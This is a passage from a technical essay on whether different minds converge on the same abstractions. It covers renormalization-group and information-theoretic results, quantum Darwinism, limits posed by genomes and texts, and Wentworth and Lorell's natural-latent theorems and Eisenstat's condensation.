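| Spin | r^(−1/4) | about 3-fold | about 10-fold |
| Energy | r^(−2) | 10,000-fold | about 100 million-fold |

Any other quantity you can measure in a small patch falls off faster with distance than these two, once you subtract the part of it that they contribute. So a few quantities dominate at ordinary finite distances, which the telephone theorem does not guarantee.

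The calculation also gives a reason to prefer one form of a summary over another, which counting bits alone did not. Suppose one mind tracks the spin of a patch and another tracks a blend of spin and energy. As the distance grows from 10 to 1,000 sites, the energy part of the blend weakens about 3,000 times more than the spin part, so at long distances the blend is just a noisier measure of the spin.

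All this depends on tolerating small errors. To predict the rest of the grid as well as possible from a block of 100 × 100 spins, you would need 396 of the block's 10,000 spins. These are the spins along its edge, which are the only ones next to spins outside the block.

### Summaries chosen for what they reveal far away

Kadanoff had to guess that the majority spin was the right thing to keep. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) replaced this guess with a search for the summary of a small patch that has the most mutual information with everything beyond a buffer zone around the patch. This is close to Wentworth's definition of a summary, but with a limit on the summary's size.

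They trained a neural network to follow the rule, using only sample arrangements of the spins. For a 2 × 2 patch and a single output, the trained network gave all four spins equal weight, as Kadanoff's block spin does. They located the critical temperature to within 1% by repeating the procedure up to four times on grids of 128 × 128 spins.

The second test was harder. In the dimer model, dominoes cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one domino. The quantity that matters at large distances behaves like an electric field rather than a larger domino. Physicists had needed a non-obvious mathematical mapping to find this field, but the network's outputs matched it without the mapping. The outputs also didn't reflect the pairs of linked spins that the researchers had added as a distraction, even though these pairs formed a regular pattern.

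With two outputs, however, one tracked the vertical field and the other tracked the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. The two directions are equivalent by symmetry, so both fields fade at the same rate with distance, which gives no reason to separate them. Two minds could therefore keep the same information about the dominoes and still divide it up differently.

The training goal also affects which summary a network learns. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a standard network to reproduce the statistics of the patch itself, it picked out entirely different patterns in the dominoes. A learner arrives at the physicist's summary if it has to predict distant parts of the system, but it may not if it only has to describe the patch it is given.

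Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, proved a general result. Let V be the patch, E the distant environment and H the summary. They choose H to minimise

I(V; H) − β × I(H; E)

The first term penalises keeping detail, the second rewards information about distant parts of the system, and β sets the weight of the second term. When β is small, the best summary is empty. Above a threshold, the best summary includes one feature of the patch, and it gains further features one at a time at higher thresholds. If forces are short-range and the buffer is wide, the first feature depends on the patch only through the quantity with the lowest scaling dimension. In the Ising model, that quantity is the magnetisation, the average direction of the spins.

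The proof uses a grid wrapped into a cylinder, and the threshold is approximately β = e^(4πΔw), where w is the width of the buffer divided by the cylinder's circumference. With w = 1 and Δ = 1/8, the value for the spin, β must exceed about 4.8. If the energy were the best quantity available, β would have to exceed about 290,000. A numerical check on a cylinder with a circumference of only three sites agreed closely with the theory.

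This is some of the best support for Wentworth's claim that summaries are roughly discrete, since features enter in steps. But it covers systems that physicists can describe with a field theory, which are usually uniform across space. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the information-maximising method as well suited to "homogeneous spatial systems". *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends it to irregular networks, where zooming out has no obvious equivalent and the summaries have to be designed carefully from place to place. Most things people have words for, such as a kitchen or a dog, are irregular in this way.

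A small summary can also be complicated to calculate. Oppenheim and colleagues trained networks on circular patches of 37 spins to find better versions of the spin and the energy. The network's version of the energy had about 3.5 times the long-range correlation of the textbook version, while its version of the spin had only about 10% more. Each summary is a single number, but simple formulas could not fully match the networks' versions, even with thousands of adjustable terms. Two learners might therefore approximate the same ideal quantity in different ways, though for the spin the textbook average is already very close.

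A small summary can be exact. Chen (2026), in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, studies a model magnet whose spins are grouped in threes. Each trio affects the others only through its majority, each trio of trios only through the majority of its majorities, and so on. Real magnets lack this exact structure, but in the model, one bit at the tenth level summarizes 59,049 spins without losing any information they carry about the rest of the magnet.

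Chen also discusses states that can occur away from thermal equilibrium, in which the region between two distant parts fails to screen them from each other. Suppose a row of a million spins is random except that the number pointing down is even. Two spins at opposite ends look unrelated, but if you know all the others, you can work out either one from the other. All you need to know about the 999,998 spins in between is whether an even number point down, so the summary is a single bit. But misreading one of those spins flips the bit, so no observer with imperfect instruments could rely on it.

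### Why most details of the laws drop out

*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's state from compressing the parameters of the laws that govern it. The second kind helps explain why one concept, such as diffusion, applies to many different materials.

Suppose particles hop along a line under one of two rules. Under rule A, a particle moves one site left or right at each step with equal probability. Under rule B, it stays put with probability 3/4 and otherwise moves two sites left or right with equal probability. Both rules give an average movement of zero and a variance of 1 per step. After one step, you can identify the rule from a single particle, because only rule A can move it an odd number of sites. After 100 steps, both rules produce nearly the same bell curve, with 7.96% of the particles back at the start under rule A and 7.99% under rule B. You would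 then need to observe roughly 100,000 particles to tell the rules apart with much confidence.

Fisher information measures this kind of sensitivity. It describes how quickly the probabilities of your observations change as you change a parameter. If your observations carry 100 times as much Fisher information about one parameter as about another, you need a hundredth as much data to estimate the first equally well. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) calculated it for a hopping model whose seven parameters are the probabilities of staying put or moving one, two or three sites in either direction.

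After one step, all seven are equally easy to measure. As more steps pass, the Fisher information becomes very uneven across their combinations. The combinations that set the rate at which particles appear, their drift and their rate of spreading are the easiest to measure, in that order. Those that affect only finer details of the curve's shape become harder and harder to measure. Scientists call the easily measured combinations stiff and the others sloppy.

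Machta and colleagues found the same hierarchy in a 13-parameter Ising model at its critical point. When they could observe every spin, two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and the external field, had large Fisher information, but the rest showed no such hierarchy. They then restricted the observations to half the sites, a quarter, and so on. The Fisher information about those two combinations barely fell, while the information about the others shrank by a roughly constant factor at each step.

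Models of radioactive decay and of signalling inside cells, where nobody has a systematic way to zoom out, are also sloppy. Measuring a sloppy combination of parameters in these models can take ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest one. But this hierarchy depends on observing collective behaviour, and experiments that measure one parameter at a time may not show it. A chemist who studies single molecules still needs the angle between the bonds in water, which nobody could work out from watching ink spread.

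Sloppiness is therefore good evidence that coarse observers of many materials would settle on the same few laws. It is weaker evidence for abstractability, which concerns the state of one particular system. For example, you can know how fast ink spreads in water without knowing where somebody put the drop.

### Many copies of a few facts

When information leaves a system in several directions, different observers may receive different parts of it. The physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism explains how they can receive the same part.

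A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of alternatives such as two different positions. Contact with surrounding light and air quickly destroys most superpositions but leaves certain states, called pointer states, intact. An everyday object in a pointer state has a fairly definite position. The same contact spreads records of the pointer state through the surroundings, which *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance* describes as "selective advertising". When two people photograph a tree, their cameras absorb different photons, but both sets carry information about the tree's position.

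The gear from earlier shows why copies lead to agreement. Suppose a million dials respond to its speed, and each is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. The majority of any nine dials is right 99.9% of the time, so two people who read separate sets of nine will agree about 99.8% of the time, even if they never meet.

*Consensus About Classical Reality in a Quantum Universe* (Touil, Yan and Zurek, 2025) proved a quantum version of this. If two fragments of the surroundings each contain 95% of the information about the system's pointer state, the fragments share at least 90% of it. The proof assumes that the system and its surroundings are in a branching state, in which each pointer state goes with a distinct set of records. It also assumes that the rest of the surroundings is large enough to finish destroying the superposition. The observers must use separate fragments, because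 measuring the system directly could disturb it.

Brandão, Piani and Horodecki (2013), in *Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism*, assumed much less. They allowed any interaction, provided that the system is finite and starts out uncorrelated with its surroundings. They proved that nearly all parts of a large enough environment can carry information about only one measurement of the system, the same one for every part, so observers cannot learn about incompatible properties.

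Under a typical random interaction, anyone with access to less than half of the surroundings would learn almost nothing. Brandão and colleagues conclude that agreement about results must come from the special kinds of interaction found in nature, not from quantum mechanics alone.

"Large enough" is also a severe condition. With an environment of 10^15 parts, ignoring the 1% that fit worst, the theorem limits the error for a single quantum bit to about 0.01, on a scale where the largest possible value is 2. For a system of ten quantum bits, the limit is in the thousands, so it rules nothing out. Better mathematics might improve these numbers but could not remove the dependence on the system's size, because a large system could still send a different part of its state to each observer.

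Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the mechanism on a small scale in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*. They used 12 superconducting quantum bits, two as the system and ten in place of photons. As they increased the number of stand-in photons from two to six to ten, the system's states clustered more tightly around two pointer states. They chose the interactions, so the experiment does not show how common such behaviour is in nature.

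Quantum Darwinism offers a physical reason why separate observers have access to the same facts, which the natural abstraction hypothesis badly needs. It does not show that these shared facts are few. Zhu and colleagues introduce the theory by asking why two people looking at a page agree about its text. Light carries many copies of every letter, not just of a summary of the text.

### Glass, turbulence and weather

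A gas's history soon stops affecting its behavior, but a glass's history affects it for much longer. In a standard demonstration, researchers cool a polymer glass, wait for it to shrink to a chosen volume, and then warm it to the temperature at which that volume is stable. The temperature, pressure and volume now all have their final values, and a gas in that state would not change. The glass swells and then shrinks back, so its behavior depends on its history in a way that those three numbers don't capture.

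This shows that the summary needs more than the usual quantities, but it may still be small. The arrangement of atoms in a window can last for centuries, but someone looking through the window needs to know only the shape of the glass and how it bends light. The magnetic grains in a hard drive, by contrast, keep whatever direction the write head gave them, and a one-terabyte drive holds eight trillion bits that may matter to someone on another continent. Koch-Janusz and Ringel left glassy and disordered systems for future work, and the theory of the critical magnet doesn't settle how large their summaries are.

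Turbulence poses a different problem because it has structure at many scales. A standard estimate is that a full description of a turbulent flow takes about Re^(9/4) numbers, where the Reynolds number Re compares the flow's inertia with its viscosity. For a Re of a million, that is about 3 × 10^13. Yet an engineer can look up the friction in a long water pipe using just two numbers, Re and the relative roughness of the pipe's wall, because the eddies influence the friction only through their average effect.

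Weather forecasters cannot average away as much detail. The largest global models divide the atmosphere into hundreds of millions of cells, and tomorrow's forecast for one city depends on the state of many of them. Beyond about two weeks, chaos makes most of that detail useless, and the best forecast is close to the seasonal average. Even the summary needed for a short-range forecast is tiny compared with the roughly 10^44 molecules in the atmosphere, so weather is technically abstractable, but that summary is still too large for anyone to hold in mind.

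In *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023), Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues look for a small summary of a system's present state that gives the most information about its future. If a few quantities change slowly while everything else changes quickly, the slow ones are the best summary, as they prove for systems without memory. Climate, ecosystems and disordered materials often have no clear gap between slow and fast processes, because they involve many processes with overlapping speeds. The method still gave interpretable summaries of satellite films of the atmosphere. But without a gap there is no obvious place to stop adding detail, and two forecasters with different needs might reasonably stop in different places.

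### The genome and other long messages

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Nearly every cell in the body has a copy, and parents pass most of the sequence on unchanged.

Much of the detail in a person's genome can have effects far away and long afterwards. A change to a single letter in the gene for one part of haemoglobin can cause sickle-cell disease in a grandchild born decades later in another country. Large stretches of the genome may do very little, but someone who wants to be ready for any question about a person's descendants cannot know in advance which letters to discard.

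Background knowledge shortens the description of a genome, but not enough to make it small. Two people's genomes differ at roughly one letter in a thousand. Given a reference genome, you could describe another person's by listing about 3 million differences, which would take about 40 million bits if the differences fell at random. That is less than 1% of what you would need without the reference, but still far too much for anyone to remember.

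Even the full genome is small compared with the cell, though. A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, or about 16,000 for every bit of the genome. A defender of abstractability could fairly say that the information relevant at a distance is still much smaller than the system. The problem is the next step of the argument, which requires a summary that a mind can use as a concept.

In the discussion of his 2021 statement, Wentworth used the DNA of trees to argue that a natural summary can be too large for a human brain. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, he wrote, much of its DNA sequence would not help predict anything far away. But because many trees are genetically similar, the sequences typical of trees can be a natural summary. People can still recognise that this summary exists, refer to it unambiguously and work out some of its properties, even if they never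 look up the sequences.

This is a good account of how people talk about genomes. Two biologists can mean the same thing by "this patient's genome" before anyone has sequenced it. The many matching copies help make the phrase unambiguous, since biologists can use a sample from almost any tissue to sequence it.

But a pointer to a summary is not enough to make the predictions that the summary allows. A doctor who knows only that a patient has a genome cannot predict sickle-cell disease. She has to look up the relevant letter, and a genealogist would look up different ones. The physics argument was supposed to show that minds share a summary because they need it to predict distant things. For genomes, people have in mind a way of finding the summary, so the argument needs a further reason why different minds would adopt the same way of finding it.

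A genome can have a very small summary for a narrower question. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (Gökmen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies *E. coli* bacterial promoters, which are stretches of about 150 base pairs that control how active a gene is. It compresses each promoter into answers to a few yes-or-no questions, chosen to give the most information about the gene's activity. Its simplest illustration has five mutants of a five-letter promoter, and only a mutation at the fourth letter turns the gene off. Asking whether the fourth letter has changed removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the gene is on, while asking about any other letter removes only 0.07 bits.

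The best questions to ask about the DNA depend on the environment. A site that has no visible effect in bacteria under chemical stress may dominate when they live on glucose. The same DNA therefore has different small summaries in different conditions, and a summary that covered every gene in every condition would be much larger.

Written texts raise the same problem. A novel of 100,000 words has about 600,000 characters. English is predictable enough that a good compressor might store it in about one bit per character, but that still leaves hundreds of thousands of bits, all of which survive in copies around the world. The summary "a story about a whale hunt" is useful to a bookseller, but an actor reading the book aloud needs the full text.

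### Where the premise holds

Abstractability is well supported for systems with many similar parts that interact mainly with their neighbours, as long as nothing protects the fine detail and small errors are acceptable. Examples include gases, magnets, spreading ink, and gears if only their turning matters. For weather and many disordered materials, the size of the summary depends heavily on how far ahead and how accurately it must predict. Where cells, machines or people copy long messages faithfully, no small summary serves every distant purpose.

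Wentworth's premise is about "most physical systems", so a genome does not refute it. By volume, nearly everything in the universe is gas, plasma or something even simpler, but a large share of everyday thought is about living things, tools, records and other people. Many of these have both kinds of information. A book has a weight and a position, which anyone in the room can use, and it also has a text. Physics gives a good reason to expect different minds to agree about the weight and the position. It also makes the text available to all of them, but it does not determine what they will call the book's subject.

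## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

Two minds can have access to the same facts and still represent them differently. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that evidence may not settle which representation someone has. In his best-known example, from 1960, a linguist hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing at rabbits will not separate the two meanings, because every rabbit has undetached parts. He discussed the same problem for scientific theories in a 1975 paper, where theories might agree about every possible observation while describing the world in different terms.

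The gear and its two dials, each wrong one time in ten, show how this can happen. Suppose Alice explains the readings by the gear's hidden speed. Bob's model has no gear. In it, the first dial is equally likely to read low or high, and the second dial matches it 82% of the time. Alice calculates the probability that both dials read high as 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. Bob calculates it as 0.5 × 0.82, which is also 0.41. Their probabilities for the other three combinations also match, so no record of these two dials, however long, will show whose model is right.

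Bob's model nevertheless has no counterpart to Alice's concept. The closest thing in it is the reading of the first dial, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the speed. A continuous range of models between theirs also makes the same predictions, including one in which the first dial errs 5% of the time and the second about 14%.

Alice's latent variable can be translated into Bob's terms if it is a function of his latent variable, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. The dials example shows that making the same predictions does not guarantee this.

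### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell, his collaborator on the mathematics of abstraction, looked for a condition under which Alice can be certain that her latent, A, is a function of Bob's latent, B, without knowing anything about how Bob's mind works. They consider two observations, X₁ and X₂, which could be two photographs of a street or two regions of a gas. They make two assumptions about both minds.

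- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once you know the latent. The latent accounts for everything that one observation reveals about the other.

Alice and Bob meet both assumptions in the dial example. The dials' errors are independent given the gear's speed. Once the first dial's reading is known, the second dial adds no information about the first. So Alice's latent needs a further property.

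- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine A, and so is X₂ alone.

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, because you can read the colour from any one of them. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is very nearly a natural latent. You can estimate it precisely from any moderately large region, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions of molecules in one region from those in another, well-separated region.

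The gear's speed fails the redundancy condition for two single dials, since either dial alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If X₁ and X₂ are instead separate banks of nine dials each, one bank leaves only about 0.005 bits, so the speed is close to a natural latent. Bob still doesn't have to believe in gears, but he has to explain why the banks nearly always agree, and whatever he uses to explain it will nearly determine the speed.

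### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

The exact version has a short proof. By redundancy, some function f₁ calculates A from X₁, and some function f₂ calculates A from X₂. Suppose Bob's latent has the value b.

1. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Both of them equal A, so they always equal each other.
3. Let p be the probability, given b, that A has some particular value. The probability that both calculations produce this value is p × p, because they are independent. It is also p, because they always agree.
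4. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. Given b, A can have only one value, and A is therefore a function of B.

Intuitively, anything that X₁ and X₂ both reveal must have reached them through B, because B is the only connection between them in Bob's model.

Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, so it matters that small errors stay small. Let H(A | B) be the average uncertainty about A that remains once you know B. Two inequalities limit it:

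H(A | B) ≤ I(A; X₁ | B) + H(A | X₁)

I(A; X₁ | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₂)

The first inequality divides the remaining uncertainty about A into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that X₁ would leave. The second holds because, given B, whatever X₁ reveals about A is either something X₂ would also reveal or something about A that X₂ leaves open. Putting them together gives

H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂)

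The uncertainty in the translation is therefore no more than Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors. For the banks of dials, whenever Bob's latent fully explains the agreement between the banks, the uncertainty is at most 0 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use any latent that mediates, and X₁ and X₂ each do, because once you know one of them, the other adds no information about it. Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever one Bob chooses. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

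The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning you can calculate it from any other, but Bob's latent may contain much more. A machine might represent the gear's speed together with the wear on each tooth. Alice's concept of speed would then be a function of the machine's latent, but not the reverse. If Bob's latent is also natural, the theorem applies both ways and each latent is a function of the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a natural latent as unique in this sense.

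The one-way guarantee may be useful in science. Physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity, but they can recover Newton's theory from it where gravity is weak and things move slowly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want today's concepts to carry over to later theories should look for natural latents. If the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory explains all the dependence between them, any natural latent over those parts is a function of the new theory's latents.

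The latent is unique only up to relabelling. Whether a rabbit is present determines whether undetached rabbit parts are present, and vice versa, so the two count as one latent under the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether Quine's "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, though no prediction depends on the difference. It also doesn't determine whether a mind stores speed and temperature separately or stores their sum and difference.

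### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem by imagining that Carol has a biased coin. Before she flips it, she considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, A, which is the more common result. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The second batch nearly always reveals A. If 700 of the second thousand flips were heads, the majority in the first thousand was surely heads too. A thousand flips reveal the coin's bias to within about 0.03, so there is real doubt only when the coin is close to fair, with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53. That interval covers 6% of the possible biases. The doubt is about 1 bit in the middle of the interval, so the average over all biases should be roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

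Bob's latent is the bias. The flips are independent once you know the bias, so the mediation error is zero. In its general form, the theorem adds the mediation error to twice the larger redundancy error, so someone who knows the bias has an uncertainty about Carol's median of at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Treating the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median with no error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, which corresponds to guessing the median wrong a little over 1% of the time.

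The median is redundant, but it is a poor mediator because it accounts for less than one of the nearly 4 bits of information that the two batches share. If you know only that most of the first batch were heads, learning that there were 900 heads would still help you predict the second batch, which will probably have about 900 as well. So Bob can work out Carol's median, but he could not work out the bias from it.

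Wentworth and Lorell say that the bias of a die is approximately a natural latent if you divide 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500. Treating each roll as a separate observation works badly, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias and the theorem's error grows with the number of observations.

Larger batches, though, bring the redundancy closer to perfect only in relative terms. Doubling the number of flips reduces the error in an estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which is worth half a bit. A second batch of the same size therefore adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however large the first batch is, while perfect redundancy would require it to add nothing. Two batches of a thousand flips share nearly 4 bits, and two batches of a million share nearly 9, so the half bit becomes a smaller fraction of what the batches share.

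### When a natural latent exists

Redundancy means that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), the same kind of equality that holds between distant layers in the telephone theorem. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of this shared quantity. An exact natural latent therefore exists whenever some quantity you can calculate from either observation accounts for all the dependence between them.

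For example, take two strings of 200 random bits whose first 100 bits are the same and whose other bits are unrelated. The shared 100 bits are an exact natural latent. You can read them from either string, and once you know them, neither string helps you predict the rest of the other.

In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner studied the highest-entropy quantity that you can calculate from either of two variables alone. Its entropy is now called the variables' common information. Common information is never more than mutual information, and an exact natural latent exists only when the two are equal. For the strings, both are 100 bits.

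In most cases the common information is zero. For example, the two single dials have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but all four combinations of readings can occur. Suppose a function f₁ of the first reading always equals a function f₂ of the second. Since a low reading on the first dial can occur with either reading on the second, f₂ must give the same value for both. The same argument applies to f₁. So both functions are constant, which means the dials have no common information.

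A tiny amount of noise has the same effect on the strings. Suppose each bit of the shared part has a one-in-a-billion chance of being copied wrong. Every pair of strings is now possible, so the common information falls from 100 bits to zero. Yet someone who reads the second string has only about three millionths of a bit of uncertainty about the first string's opening 100 bits. Almost everything in the physical world has some noise, so hardly any natural latents are exact. This is why Wentworth and Lorell needed theorems that hold when the conditions are nearly true.

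Most of the examples from physics qualify again if small errors are allowed. In a system that changes over time, some features may be almost certain to last for a given period while the rest are thoroughly scrambled. The features that last are then an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the period, as the conserved quantities are for the gas in a box.

It does not make every pair of observations suitable. For the two single dials, Alice could use a constant as her latent, but that would leave all 0.32 bits of dependence unexplained. If she used one dial's reading, the other dial would leave 0.68 bits of uncertainty about it. If she used the speed, either dial would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. None of these errors is small compared with the dependence between the dials.

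The proof doesn't require a natural latent to be small. A person's genome is close to a natural latent between two of their cells, and a novel is close to one between two printed copies. These cases were problems for abstractability but not for translation, which depends on several places containing the same information. Quantum Darwinism, with its many records of the same fact, comes closer to this requirement than the claim that distant things respond to only a few numbers does.

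### Latents that contain noise

The redundancy condition above requires each observation to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker version, in which once you know either observation, the other adds no information about the latent. They call latents that meet the stronger condition deterministic and those that meet the weaker one stochastic.

The difference matters because a stochastic latent can contain private noise. Suppose Alice's latent is the gear's speed plus the result of an imaginary coin toss. Neither bank of dials contains any information about the coin, so the second bank adds nothing about it once she knows the first, and the weaker condition is nearly satisfied. But Bob's latent cannot determine how the coin landed, so stochastic latents are not unique.

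They are, however, easier to find in practice. A researcher can search a dataset for three measured variables, each of which makes the other two approximately independent. Any one of the three is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two. The pair conjectured that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one also exists, and in 2025 they offered a $500 prize for a proof.

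The conjecture is easy to prove when the errors are exactly zero. The possible combinations of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks. The observations are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. When the errors are small but not zero, the blocks overlap slightly, and it is hard to show that a small error stays small.

Four months after offering the prize, the pair published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. (The symbol ∃ means "there exists".) They first replaced the latent with a fresh random draw based on one observation alone, which satisfied one of the redundancy conditions perfectly. They then merged overlapping values of the latent until it became a function of that observation. The errors were supposed to grow by at most a factor of about nine.

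In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe trying to improve that factor. After about twenty hours on the proof, they found a fatal flaw in the step that replaces the latent with a fresh draw, which relied on an approximation that fails for some very small probabilities. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that the error from this step could grow without limit. The theorems about Alice and Bob were unaffected because they use the deterministic definition from the start.

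The conjecture still looked true. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for cases in which the sum of the three errors was much larger for the best deterministic latent than for the best stochastic one. With two yes-or-no observations, the largest ratio they found between the sums was about 1.82. With three-valued observations, they found ratios of about 1.79 in a long search. They could not prove the conjecture, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might do so within a year or two.

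A proof took about a year. In August 2026, after a month of experiments with AI models that write proofs, Lorell published one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He proved that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and the proof settled that version too. Lorell's collaborators have since lowered the constant to 96. It cannot be lower than about 1.948, so the early numerical searches had missed the worst cases. Another computer-checked proof, written largely by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, covers any number of observations, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

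The result connects stochastic latents, which researchers can search for in data, to deterministic latents, which are unique. If researchers find a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits, a deterministic one with a total error of less than 0.1 bits must also exist. But the proof does not give a convenient way to construct it.

A factor of 96 is also too large to help in many cases. Alice can always use a latent that never varies, and its only error is the mutual information between the observations. The new bound improves on this only if the stochastic error is less than about a hundredth of that mutual information. For the batches of a thousand flips, the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, half a bit for each redundancy condition, and the batches share nearly 4 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful about them, and even the best conceivable factor would allow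 an error of about 2 bits. A smaller factor would matter most for everyday concepts, which are unlikely to fit the conditions to within a hundredth.

### Many latents instead of one

A natural latent is a single variable that covers all the information two observations share. Minds have many concepts, and some apply to only a few of the things they observe. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation addresses how to divide up the shared information.

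The theory starts from data compression. Harwood (2026) explains in *Condensation* that the entropy of a set of variables is a lower limit on the average length of a code that describes them. But a code that gets close to this limit can be useless for answering a particular question, because you may have to decode all of it first. Eisenstat asks how to organise information so that you need to fetch as little as possible for whichever questions come up.

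Demski (2025), in an essay also called *Condensation*, illustrates this with an information desk. The clerks have a set of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Facts about differential equations help answer questions about both fluids and animal populations, so they should go in one notebook with both tags. If they were copied into separate notebooks for fluids and populations, the clerk would fetch them twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects.

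In the mathematical version, the answers are variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and the amount of text is entropy. Whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, the clerk also fetches every notebook that has all of its tags and more, so the first notebook counts only for the information it adds to the others. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the total information counted this way equals the entropy of the answers, which means the clerk fetches nothing unnecessary.

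Suppose a house has four weather displays, two in the kitchen and two in the bedroom. Each shows the outdoor temperature and the temperature of its room. The outdoor temperature takes 3 bits to record, and each room adds another 3. The two rooms' temperatures are independent given the outdoor temperature.

The natural latent depends on which displays you compare. It is the outdoor temperature for a kitchen display and a bedroom display, but both the outdoor and kitchen temperatures for the two kitchen displays. Comparing the two kitchen displays gives no reason to store those temperatures separately rather than as their sum and difference.

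Condensation uses all four displays at once. The best arrangement has one latent for the outdoor temperature, tagged with every display, and one latent for each room, tagged only with that room's displays. To answer a question about any single display, a mind then has to read 6 bits, which is the entropy of what that display shows. If the kitchen temperature were also stored in the latent tagged with every display, the mind would have to read 9 bits to answer a question about a bedroom display. Storing the sum and difference of the outdoor and kitchen temperatures would be no better, because the mind would have to read both to work out the outdoor temperature. So condensation gives a reason to store the outdoor temperature on its own, which counting the bits shared by two observations did not.

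Two perfect condensations can still have different latents. Alice's kitchen latent might be the kitchen's temperature, while Bob's is how many degrees warmer the kitchen is than the outdoors. Each takes 3 bits to specify once you know the outdoor temperature, so both condensations are perfect. You can calculate Alice's kitchen latent from Bob's only if you also have his outdoor latent.

Eisenstat proved that this holds generally. If Alice and Bob have perfect condensations of the same variables, each of Alice's latents is a function of those of Bob's latents that have at least the same tags. This guarantee is weaker than the one for natural latents, where one of Alice's latents is a function of just one of Bob's. The natural latent theorem is the special case in which only one latent is shared and no other latent has all of its tags and more.

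The two theories are also closely related in the approximate case. You can turn a natural latent into a condensation by tagging it with all the observations and giving each observation another latent for whatever is peculiar to it. Conversely, if you take any group of observations from a good condensation and collect all the latents that contribute to more than one of them, you get a weak natural latent. A weak natural latent is a mediator that you can recover from all but one of the observations in the group, though perhaps not from a single observation. It also satisfies the full redundancy condition if the observations in the group have nothing in common except what the whole group shares.

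Some sets of variables have no good condensation. One example is the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so no latent variable can usefully serve two of them, and each needs its own 1-bit latent. Looking up all three values therefore requires reading 3 bits, although they contain only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third.

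Demski also doubts that the model describes thinking well. It includes the effort of fetching information but not of calculating with it, and the rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial to him. He reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to describe what different agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Demski notes that the mathematics so far identifies a correct set of latents, apart from differences in how one writes them down.

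### What the two minds must already share

The exact proof needs less than Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which would be hard to meet if one of them were a person and the other a machine that predicts much better. It requires only that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree in Bob's model and that his latent mediates there. Suppose Bob knows about a flaw in the cameras that makes the noise in two photographs of a bicycle similar. His probabilities for the pixels will differ from Alice's, and his latent will need to include the flaw. But if he agrees that both photographs always show the same colour, his latent still determines the colour. Bob's extra knowledge is therefore not an obstacle in itself. The guarantee would begin to weaken only if he expected the two photographs to show different colours.

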